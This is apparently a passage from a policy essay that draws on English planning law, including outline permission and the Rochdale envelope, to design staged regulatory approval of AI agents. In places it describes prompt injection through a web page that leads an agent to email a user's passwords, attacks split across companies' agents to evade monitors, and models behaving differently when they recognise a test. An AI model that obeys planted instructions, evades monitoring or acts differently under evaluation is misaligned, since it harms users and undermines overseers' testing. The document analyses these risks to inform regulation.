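A height limit works well because anyone can measure a building, a taller one usually blocks more light, and two extra storeys are hard to hide. The four limits in the example permission vary widely in how well they meet these three standards.

Counting the company's accounts would be a poor way to measure the limit on users, because one account may belong to a student or to a business with 10,000 staff, and a reseller could put the agent inside its own app and serve a whole country through a single login. The limit would have to apply to the number of people and organisations that give the agent instructions, including through someone else's product. Even then, only some kinds of harm grow with the number of users. A fault that sends private emails to the wrong people does roughly ten times as much damage with ten times as many users, but a cyberattack needs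 only one user.

The 8-hour limit has the opposite problem. It tracks the danger more closely but is harder to define. The company's logs will show when a run began and ended, but an agent could save its notes after 7 hours and 59 minutes, stop, and start a new run that reads them. A person might also click "continue" every few hours without looking at anything. To close these gaps, the condition would have to treat linked runs as one and require a person to review the agent's work before the clock restarts.

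A limit in clock hours also restricts less as models get faster, since an agent that works twice as quickly can do twice as much in an 8-hour run. The regulator could instead limit the size of the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes people. This is closer to what matters but much less exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 8 hours could really be anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a legal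 limit would depend on the horizon itself, not on how fast it grows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. For a binding condition, a crude limit in clock hours is probably better, provided the regulator sets it low.

The limit on tools is the weakest of the four. An inspector can easily check that an agent has no more than three tools, but an agent that can browse the web and run code can already do most of what other tools would let it do. It could make a payment through a bank's website or write a program that posts to social media, without the company adding a tool. The company could also bundle 50 functions together and call them one tool. The accounts, passwords and outside systems the agent can reach matter more than the number of tools,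 so the operative part should list permitted actions and forbid the rest.

The limit on hosting is the easiest to justify because the weights either have or have not left the company's servers, and keeping them there preserves the power to switch the agent off, on which every other limit depends. A planning application marks its site with a red line on a plan, and "its own servers" needs an equally precise definition because AI companies rent computers from cloud providers in many countries. The regulator could require a list of data centres and treat any other location as outside the site. A thief would ignore the limit, so the company also needs a duty to protect the weights.

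The limits can also cause problems in combination. If each of the million users starts one 8-hour run a day, the agents work 8 million hours a day. But nothing in the schedule stops each user from starting 20 runs at once, which would raise the total to 160 million hours. The example permission has no equivalent of the overall cap of 300 homes, though a limit on simultaneous runs would supply one.

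A larger gap is that none of the four limits concerns the model's capability, so the company could swap in a much stronger model than the one the regulator examined and stay within the schedule. The regulator could name a particular version in the operative part, but then every minor update would need a new approval. To separate minor updates from major ones, the regulator needs a measure of capability.

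### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI has proposed one. A language model reads text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To score the model, testers look at the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test, and perplexity is the exponential of the result. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second has a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen evenly among four options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss*, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

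In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that the intelligence of modern models comes mostly from this stage and that other methods largely harness it. He suggested that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. According to his figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

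On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not propose a number, a body to check it or a penalty. Their plan is like a parameter plan with the heights still blank. The SAFE AI Act's bounds on the growth of capabilities would need a similar figure.

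Any numerical limit might not last long. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR and calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.1 below the current best model's log-perplexity would have lasted four and a half years at the old rate, but would last less than eight months at the new one.

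The acceleration may partly be catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rate could fall again. Broader capability indices do not show the same break in trend. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A regulator choosing a limit would not have to settle this, but it should avoid fixing a number for several years based on ten months of data.

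Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as solving problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives figures for four older OpenAI models.

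| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although their losses are almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable.

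The size of this gap is roughly known for models with public weights. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It estimated that capability scores rose 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity, or 52% of the overall rate of 13.3 points. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because a company that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself.

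Perplexity is also hard to compare and easy to distort. Each company has measured it on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the levels. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the distortion with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but perhaps not a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data that worsens the score.

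Larsen and colleagues still think the cap would do more good than harm. They believe that an independent body could build a shared test fairly easily, that technical auditors would probably catch the worst gaming, and that companies could add other limits later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the cap, and could then progress very rapidly if someone lifted or broke it.

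In the example permission, the regulator would use perplexity to detect when the company has changed the model by more than a routine update, not to measure danger. A large fall in log-perplexity (the model's loss) on a test that the regulator keeps secret would be a good warning of such a change, but an unchanged score would prove very little. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140. Under a limit on loss alone, Anthropic could have moved from 3.5 to 3.7 without asking the regulator. The permission should therefore lapse for any model that passes a stated limit on either loss or capability, and the company should have to run both tests before each update.

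## Assessing the risks of everything the first approval allows

Even with firm limits, a first approval lets its holder choose between many projects, so the authority needs to know how much harm the worst of them could do. The High Court worked out how English councils should assess this in two cases about a business park at Rochdale, and planners now call the approach the "Rochdale envelope".

### A permission without a size

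In February 1998 the developer Wilson Bowden Properties and English Partnerships, a government regeneration agency, applied for outline permission for Kingsway Business Park on a 213-hectare site. They reserved every matter the law allowed. They answered the application form's questions about traffic, machinery and building materials by saying that the details were not available or would come later. Planners call this kind of application a "bare outline".

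The developers attached a masterplan and a schedule of likely uses, which listed 356,880 square metres of floorspace, about 60 homes and 32 hectares of land for recreation. They labelled the plan illustrative and the figures indicative, so neither was binding. But the project needed an environmental statement, and the consultants who wrote it had nothing else to assess, so they predicted the effects of a park that followed the masterplan.

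The council granted permission that August and gave the developers ten years to submit the details. It excluded the masterplan from the approval by condition, because it thought the plan too sketchy to settle the layout, and a second condition required a new layout document. A third changed the area for warehouses and therefore the room left for everything else.

Local residents took the council to court, and Mr Justice Sullivan quashed the permission in the Queen's Bench Division's *R. v Rochdale M.B.C* (1999), which lawyers call *Tew* after one of the residents. The council had approved a different business park from the one it had studied, and nobody knew how big it would be because the permission did not limit floorspace or the number of homes. The permission also allowed buildings across the whole site, so the council could not have insisted later on keeping the 32 hectares of open land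 that its director of environment had cited in reply to objectors who feared overdevelopment.

The council argued that its conditions gave it full control over the details, and that nobody could sensibly guess the details of a scheme that would evolve over a decade. Sullivan did not accept that later control was enough, because the council had agreed to the principle of the development by granting outline permission. If it found at the reserved-matters stage that the development would cause serious harm and that no precaution would be adequate, it would be "powerless to prevent the development from proceeding". The public would also have fewer rights to comment by then. English law now provides for further environmental assessment at the reserved-matters stage in some cases, but the regulations of the time did not, so the council needed evidence of the environmental effects before its first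 decision.

An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the company in the example permission submits good test results for an agent that has only the email tool, with staff reviewing every run that the monitor flags. The regulator then approves three tools and leaves the monitoring plan for later. The company does not have to keep the reviewers, so it may never release the product that it tested.

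A mismatch can also arise unintentionally, because testing takes time and developers keep working on the model meanwhile. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its conclusions on 23 September. Anthropic released the model on 9 November. A regulator that relied on tests like these would need a condition requiring the company either to release the tested snapshot or to repeat the tests on the final version.

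The safeguards have to match as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Tests of what Mythos can do therefore reveal a lot about Fable's underlying abilities, but they can't show how often Fable's stricter safeguards would stop a harmful request.

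### The permission that survived

The developers revised their application, the consultants wrote a new environmental statement, and the council granted permission again in December 1999. One of the original challengers went back to court, but Sullivan upheld the permission in the High Court case *R v Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council ex parte Milne* (2000), known as *Milne (No 2)*.

The new application, still an outline, divided the buildings among 20 plots. It fixed the buildings' positions and access on seven plots and reserved every matter on the other 13. But a schedule now gave the use, floorspace, height and parking for each plot. Plot T, the largest, was to have a single warehouse of 80,412 square metres, 25 metres high, with 804 parking spaces. The developers could still decide its architecture, materials and landscaping later.

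The council then used conditions to tie the permission to what the consultants had assessed. The developers had to keep substantially to the assessed layout and could not exceed the scheduled height on any plot. They had to leave the land along a brook undeveloped, apart from paths and drainage works, and carry out the environmental statement's measures for reducing harm. The council said it imposed the layout condition because a material change might have effects that nobody had assessed.

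The challenger's barrister argued that outline permission was never compatible with environmental assessment. Any reserved matter might affect the environment, he said, so a developer should have to settle every detail first and apply again to change any of them. Sullivan thought this would be pointless for a project of this kind. The developers expected to spend 15 to 20 years filling the park and could not know which firms would want plots. If they drew every building now, the environmental statement would be "an immensely detailed work of fiction", because it would assess a project that nobody was likely to build.

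He accepted flexibility on three conditions, which form the core of the Rochdale envelope:

1. The application acknowledges that the details will evolve, and sets clearly defined parameters for them.
2. The environmental assessment takes account of that evolution and reports the likely significant effects of a project that may change within the parameters.
3. The authority imposes conditions that keep the project within the parameters that the developer applied for and the consultants assessed.

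When all three hold, approving the reserved matters does not change the project, because the assessment has already covered every version the council can approve. The council decides whether it has enough information, and the court will overrule it only in an extreme case. If the developer asks for more flexibility than it needs, the council can demand more detail or refuse permission.

An AI company could fairly use the argument about fiction for part of its application. It doesn't know who its customers will be next year, so a list of their settings would be guesswork. The argument is much weaker for the model. Once the company has trained it, testers can examine it directly, so the regulator has little reason to accept a description instead.

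Some of Sullivan's other reasoning is riskier to apply to AI. He held that an environmental statement has to cover likely significant effects, not every conceivable one. The council might in theory approve a warehouse in a shocking colour, but this was unlikely, so the consultants could ignore it. For AI, some of the least likely outcomes matter most. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths. An AI law would need to require assessment of unlikely but very severe outcomes as well as likely ones.

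Sullivan also let the developers postpone some precautions. The site might have had bats and great crested newts, and he accepted a promise to survey each plot before work began and then agree protective measures with English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser. He relied on the existence of well-established ways to protect such animals. No monitor for AI agents has a comparable record, so a regulator that leaves the whole monitoring plan to the second stage is assuming that a good enough monitor will exist.

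### Finding the worst case

The Rochdale consultants assessed a warehouse without knowing its final design by assuming the lowest standards that a reasonable council might accept for the reserved details, which they called the worst case. The challenger's barrister objected that the law requires an assessment of *likely* effects, and that its purpose is to improve the environment, not to check whether the worst outcome is tolerable. Sullivan thought this approach suitably cautious, because precautions designed for the worst case should also be adequate for anything milder.

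The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2018), usually known as Advice Note Nine, turns his reasoning into a working method. The Inspectorate wrote it for a separate system for approving very large projects such as offshore wind farms, whose developers often don't know which turbines they will buy. The method is roughly as follows.

1. The developer lists what it has not decided and explains why.
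2. It sets parameters, such as the maximum number of turbines and the maximum height of the blade tips.
3. It works out which settings are likely to cause the greatest harm, and assesses the project at those settings.
4. It checks whether several minor effects could combine into a serious one, and adds the effects of other developments.
5. The consent contains the same parameters as the assessment, so the finished project cannot do worse than the version that the developer assessed.

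The third step may have more than one answer. A wind farm with a few very tall turbines may be visible from further away, while one with many shorter turbines may disturb more of the seabed. Lucy Whitter, an environmental scientist, notes that in a mixed-use scheme, one balance of uses may be worst for traffic and another for waste or energy. The worst effects may also occur partway through construction. She advises assessors to consider any version of the scheme that the parameters allow. If one would be seriously harmful, they should tell the designers early enough to narrow the parameters and exclude it.

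The method stops working when the parameters are too wide. Six undecided features with four options each give 4,096 possible schemes, and assessors may be unable to tell which is the worst. The Inspectorate warns developers to consider whether they can robustly assess the effects of so many undecided parameters. It also warns against a range so broad that the consent effectively covers a different project from the one the developer assessed.

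A very wide range of permitted uses also makes the assessment less useful. If an outline permission allowed any industrial use, the worst case might be a large chemical works, and assessing that would reveal little about the offices the developer had in mind. The council would have to refuse a scheme that was probably harmless, or dismiss the worst case as unrealistic and go back to assessing the developer's illustration, which was the mistake in *Tew*.

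### The example permission at its limits

For the example permission, the method requires a test with a million users who each run the agent for 8 hours with all three tools. Because the company has also reserved its safeguards, the test must include the weakest safeguards that it could later get approved.

The Rochdale consultants could estimate the lowest standards a reasonable council would accept because councils had approved thousands of warehouses. No AI regulator has approved a monitor, so nobody knows what one would accept. The regulator should therefore state a minimum in the first approval. It might require the monitor to stop at least 90% of a fixed set of simulated attacks, and the testers would then use a monitor that only just met this standard. Without a minimum, they would have to assume a monitor that stops almost nothing.

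| Subject | Convenient assumption | Case to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A million honest customers | Some malicious ones, who have passed the weakest identity check that the permission allows |
| Unsupervised runs | A typical run of a few minutes | Runs of 8 hours, many of them at once |
| Tools | Each tool separately | All three in the same run |
| Monitoring | The company's best monitor | The weakest monitor that the permission allows |
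| Order of release | Low-risk customers first | The highest-risk customers first |

The tools need to be tested together for the same reason that the Inspectorate asks developers to assess minor effects in combination. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page, hoping the agent will treat them as orders from its user. An agent with only a browser might produce a misleading summary, but one that can also run code and send email could search the user's files for passwords and email them to the attacker. Testing each tool separately might reveal only minor problems and miss the theft.

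The risks also depend on other companies' agents, just as the traffic problems a new estate might cause depend on traffic from neighbouring estates, which a council also considers. A criminal might divide an attack between two companies' agents so that neither company's monitor receives enough information to detect it. The applicant can't assess this risk alone because it has no access to a competitor's logs. The regulator would have to collect information from all the companies and give each applicant's testers what they need.

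The public also took part in the Rochdale process. Sullivan observed that residents with local knowledge can add significantly to what a developer says about a site. Security researchers and customers could likewise add to what a company says about its agent, but only if the company publishes its risk report before the regulator grants the first approval. If they see the report only at the second stage, they can no longer argue against uses the regulator has already accepted.

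### When the largest deployment is not the worst

A single test at the maximum settings is enough only if the risk never falls when any of the parameters rises. Write *R*(*u*, *h*, *t*) for the risk with *u* users, runs of *h* hours and *t* tools. If *R* never falls as *u*, *h* or *t* increases, then

*R*(*u*, *h*, *t*) ≤ *R*(1,000,000, 8, 3)

for every deployment within the limits, and one assessment covers them all. If the risk can fall as one of them rises, a smaller deployment may be the worst case, and the test will miss it.

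Housing schemes sometimes break this rule. Suppose the school on the estate of 300 homes opens only after the developer has finished 200 of the homes. Parents will drive their children to schools elsewhere until then, so the morning traffic may be worse with 200 homes than with 300.

The quality of review could have the same effect for the AI agent. Suppose the company launches on a large scale and receives 100 harmful requests. It reviews the runs closely, so the agent completes 10% of these requests and causes 10 harms. Now suppose the company launches on a smaller scale and reviews the runs lightly to save money. It receives 50 harmful requests, but the agent completes 60% of them and causes 30 harms.

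| Deployment | Harmful requests | Share completed | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with close review | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Small, with light review | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Large, with light review | 100 | 60% | 60 |

These figures are invented, but the result would hold with a smaller difference. The small launch is worse than the large one whenever light review lets the agent complete more than 20% of harmful requests. Companies might plausibly choose light review for a small launch, because a pilot with few users looks safe and may not seem worth an expensive monitor.

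A regulator that tested only the large launch, with the close review the company planned, would report 10 harms, but the worst case is 60 if the permission leaves the standard of review open. The regulator can fix this by adding a condition that the agent must complete no more than 10% of harmful requests in a standard test, whatever the size of the launch. The expected number of harms is then at most a tenth of the number of harmful requests. Harmful requests increase with the number of users, so the largest launch is the worst case again.

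Removing a tool can also raise the risk. Without its email tool, the agent might contact people through forms on websites, which a monitor that reads only emails would miss. Testers should therefore try smaller sets of tools as well as the full set. Three tools make only seven combinations of one or more, so testers can try them all. If the company bundled 50 functions into the permission, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations, and the regulator would face the problem the Inspectorate warns about.

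### What tests can show before release

All of this assumes that testers can measure what happens at the settings they choose. The assessors at Rochdale largely could because, as the council's officer explained, a warehouse's size and mass determine most of its effect on the view, and window positions and materials change it only slightly. A model's behaviour is harder to predict from its main features, and several recent findings suggest that tests before release can be misleading.

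One problem is that most benchmarks report a model's best or average performance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe this as measuring the ceiling and hiding the floor. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and 100% when allowed to retry. But their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

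These numbers exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Pictures accounted for 73% of the errors. The test also uses single questions, not long tasks with tools, so it doesn't measure agents directly. But small failure rates matter more in long runs. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

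A regulator reading a company's results needs to know the most a model can do at a dangerous task, because a criminal can keep trying until the model succeeds. It also needs to know how badly a safeguard can perform, because the same criminal will look for the one wording that the safeguard misses. An average score understates the danger in both cases.

Even an upper bound on a model's capabilities is becoming hard to establish. For its June report on Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set such a bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish the bound. It said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. It still concluded that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this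 partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. That judgement may well be sound, but the Rochdale method needs a figure for the worst case, and a test that is too easy for the model can only give a figure below it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a warehouse has the same height whether or not an inspector is present. Models can now often recognise tests, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal states and scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

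In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) credits Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness and acknowledging that it affects the company's confidence in its models' safety. But cheema criticises the company for saying almost nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, which is what a regulator would most need to know. The regulator could correct for a model that is only slightly more careful in tests, but the results could be worthless if the model avoids serious misconduct only when it detects a test. The regulator could not tell which is the case from the 43% figure alone. It could ask for pairs of tests that differ only in how realistic they seem, and treat a large difference in behaviour as a reason to refuse long unsupervised runs.

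The tests for biological weapons raise a different worry, that a model's ability might jump suddenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose skill is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

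It reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2, after asking teams to work on difficult scientific problems using the model. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

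The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold the models back, and he wants Anthropic to state what result would have triggered the higher threshold. His request is reasonable because the estimated saving in working time almost doubled while feasibility remained low, so the decision depends heavily on which measure counts for more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility of sudden change as a limitation in its discussion of models that might act against their developers' wishes, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

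### Safety margins and narrower approvals

A regulator can grant a first approval even when test results are uncertain. Engineers rarely know the exact strength of a beam, so they make it stronger than the calculations require. An AI regulator could use similar margins and approve less than the evidence seems to support. Companies already use such margins to some extent. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity safeguards because the model had become better at hacking, and accepted that the safeguards would continue to block some harmless requests.

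A margin is easy to calculate if the regulator knows the likely size of the error. Suppose tests show the agent completing 10% of harmful requests under close review, but the true figure could be three times as high. With 100 harmful requests, the company might cause 30 harms instead of 10. To keep the total at about 10 in that case, the regulator would have to cut the number of users until the company could expect only 33 harmful requests.

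Nobody knows how far off test results are likely to be when a model's ability jumps suddenly or when it behaves differently in tests, so any margin for these is largely a guess. A narrower envelope helps more, because it limits the damage even if nobody knows why the tests were wrong. The regulator could replace the limits in the example permission with those of the company's first real plan, which covers 50,000 small businesses, 4-hour runs, and only web browsing and email. Testers would have far fewer combinations to examine, and a mistake would affect a twentieth as many customers.

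The drawback of this protection is that a company gets less certainty from its first approval if it can plan for only 50,000 customers. It must also return for another approval sooner, which reduces the saving from having two stages.

Having fewer users is also of limited use against disasters that a single user could cause, such as a biological attack. The regulator should exclude uses that carry this risk from the first approval and allow them only for vetted organisations, under a separate approval, much as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos.

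## Approving the details and enforcing the limits

A regulator still has to judge each deployment when the company submits the details, however narrow the first approval was. English councils judge the details of a development through the reserved-matters application, where they have much less freedom to refuse than at the outline stage. They then have to check whether the developer builds what they approved.

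### The second application

*The Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (England) Order 2015* requires little more than a written application that identifies the outline permission and includes the plans and drawings the council needs to deal with the reserved matters. For the layout of the 300 homes, the council would expect a drawing of every street and plot. A reserved-matters application normally costs as much as a full application, but Planning Portal lists a flat fee of £588 for a developer who has already paid that amount.

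An AI company would need to identify its first approval and the exact version of the model, and submit a monitoring plan and the results of tests on that version. The regulator should return an incomplete application immediately. Otherwise, most of a two-week check could go on requests for missing evidence.

The public has weaker rights to be consulted on reserved matters than on the original application. When a council receives an application for planning permission for a major scheme, it must publish details online and in a newspaper, and either put up a site notice or write to the neighbours. People normally have 21 days to comment, according to the government's guidance, *Consultation and pre-decision matters*. The council must also consult specialist bodies, such as the Environment Agency, about certain kinds of development. As worded in the Order, these duties cover applications for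 planning permission, and a developer who applies for approval of reserved matters already has permission. Many councils write to neighbours anyway. The Order does expressly require a county council deciding reserved matters to give the district council 21 days to make recommendations first.

This arrangement suits housing fairly well, because residents often care most about whether homes are built on the field at all. It would suit the example permission badly, because the first application would contain little about the final monitor, so security researchers could contribute most at the second stage. An AI law should therefore require consultation at both stages. Publishing the full monitoring plan might help attackers avoid the monitor, but the regulator could publish a summary and show the full plan to vetted experts.

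The council has 13 weeks to decide the details of a major scheme and eight weeks for a smaller one. If it misses the deadline, the developer does not get approval by default. The Order allows default approval under some ordinary conditions, but not for reserved matters. If a developer has asked the council to approve something under one of these conditions and heard nothing for six weeks, it can serve a notice. If the council still does not answer, the condition counts as satisfied once the eight-week decision period has ended and the developer has given at least 14 days' notice.

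An AI regime should treat safeguards like reserved matters, so that the regulator's silence does not count as approval. Otherwise, a company could get a weak monitor approved by applying when the regulator was busy. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would instead let a developer release a model when the evaluator runs late.

A developer can appeal to the Secretary of State for a fresh decision if the council refuses approval or doesn't decide, but appeals are slow by AI standards. The developer in *C G Fry* appealed in April 2022 because the council had not decided whether to approve details required by several conditions, and the inspector ruled in November. If a regulator rejected an AI company's monitor, the company would probably submit a better one rather than wait seven months for an appeal. It would still need protection from a regulator that never answered, so a law could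 give a specialist panel a few weeks to decide while the deployment stayed on hold.

### Officers or councillors

Since 31 October 2026, elected councillors have had no say in many of these decisions. Each council used to choose which applications its officers would decide, according to an explanatory memorandum published by the UK Parliament. The government wanted a standard approach across England, partly to speed up decisions.

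Under the new scheme, the size of the outline permission determines who can decide the reserved matters. The government's response to its consultation, *Planning committee reform* (2026), sets the threshold at 500 homes or 50,000 square metres of floorspace. Above it, the details can go to the planning committee under the same test as other large applications. At or below it, officers always decide. Councillors may therefore get to vote on whether 300 homes should go on the field, but not on the layout.

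The government changed its mind twice before settling on this rule. In May 2025 it proposed that officers decide all reserved matters. A later draft would have let committees consider the details of any scheme built in phases, because circumstances can change over many years. Professional bodies strongly supported that draft, individuals and developers strongly opposed it, and councils were about evenly split. Some opponents wanted officers to decide everything, complaining that councillors too often called in the details because they objected to the development itself. Others wanted committees to decide everything so that the public could check whether the details complied with the outline permission.

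The complaint about councillors is plausible, because a committee that dislikes an estate but can no longer refuse it may look for faults in the layout instead. But the new scheme also removes a way for the public to challenge officers' judgement. Maidstone Borough Council's *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October* tells residents that they can still comment on applications and speak for three minutes at committee, but that individual councillors and parish councils can no longer send an application there. If the committee's chair and the chief planning officer disagree about a larger scheme, the officer has the final say, according to London Forum. The government must review the scheme by 31 October 2028. Eichler (2026) reported in *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns* that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants the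 review in 2027.

An AI regulator could divide the work similarly, with its board deciding first-stage applications and its staff deciding the details. The board should also decide the details whenever the company relies on an untested kind of safeguard or wants to give a tool to a new sector. The number of users would be a poor threshold for sending details to the board, because a deployment to 500 biology laboratories could be more dangerous than one to 500,000 people who want help with their calendars.

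### No second decision on the principle

The rule that a council cannot reopen what it approved in outline is almost 60 years old. Lord Justice Diplock, sitting as a High Court judge, applied it in *Shemara* (1967). *Thirkwell* (1978), a case against the Secretary of State, took the same approach.

The House of Lords explained in *Kingsway Investments* (1971) that if a council could reject every set of details, it could cancel a permission indirectly without paying the compensation that revocation requires.

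*Proberun* (1990) shows how this can leave a council with a poor junction. The council had reserved the access to a housing site, and the developer needed land it did not control to build a junction with good enough visibility. The Court of Appeal held that the council could insist on the best access available on the developer's own land, but could not refuse every possible access. If a safe junction was essential, the council needed to secure one before granting outline permission.

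The Court of Appeal upheld the rule again in *Chieveley* (1999) and *Redrow* (2004). In *Redrow*, Lord Justice Mummery focused on the wording of the condition, not the general planning position at the time the developer applied. If the council adopts a new plan directing housing to the other side of town after approving the 300 homes, that change might justify revoking the permission and paying compensation, but it is not a reason to refuse the layout. *Paul Newman New Homes* (2021) confirmed that some development within the outline permission must remain acceptable.

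In *C G Fry*, the UK Supreme Court illustrated the limit with a condition that required the council's approval for a tree-protection scheme. The council can refuse a scheme whose fences are too close to the roots, but it cannot refuse an acceptable one to achieve another aim, such as reducing traffic. When it judges the scheme, it can take account of policies on the subject of the condition, including a later policy that recommends a better way to protect trees.

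An AI regulator under the same rule could judge a monitoring plan by the latest guidance on monitors, and so could reject a type of monitor that had seemed adequate when it granted the first approval a year earlier. But it could not reject a good plan because it had since become worried about the agent's effect on jobs.

### Reading the conditions together

A council may look beyond the condition it is applying when the details would conflict with another part of the same permission. *Whiteside* (2023) concerned a housing scheme in the London borough of Croydon. One condition required the homes to meet an accessibility standard, and another required the council to approve a plan of the finished ground levels. The council approved a plan whose levels would have prevented the scheme from fully meeting the standard.

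The judge held that the council should have considered this conflict when it decided whether the plan was satisfactory. He treated the permission as a whole, so the council could not approve details under one condition if they undermined another. He let the approval stand because he found that the council would have reached the same decision anyway.

In *C G Fry*, the government relied on *Whiteside* to argue that councils could consider more issues at the second stage. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the issue in *Whiteside* came from a condition of the permission. A council cannot use *Whiteside* to raise a concern that the permission does not mention.

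The example permission could easily produce a similar conflict. Suppose the company submits a plan for verifying users that lets resellers check their own customers and keep the results private. Even if the checks were good, the company would not know how many people used the agent, so it could not show that it was keeping to the limit of 1 million in condition 3. Under *Whiteside*, the regulator could refuse the plan for that reason.

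### One reserved matter, drafted twice

The regulator should draft each reserved matter carefully, because the second decision depends on the wording of the first approval. English courts interpret a condition as a reasonable reader would in the context of the whole permission, so a regulator could not rely on an intention it never wrote down. Here are two ways of reserving the monitoring plan in the example permission.

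- **Narrow:** "Before each deployment, the regulator must approve the technical design of the automatic monitor."
- **Broad:** "Before each deployment, the regulator must approve the company's arrangements for preventing, detecting and stopping harm by the agent, including its monitor, its staff and the length of runs for those customers."

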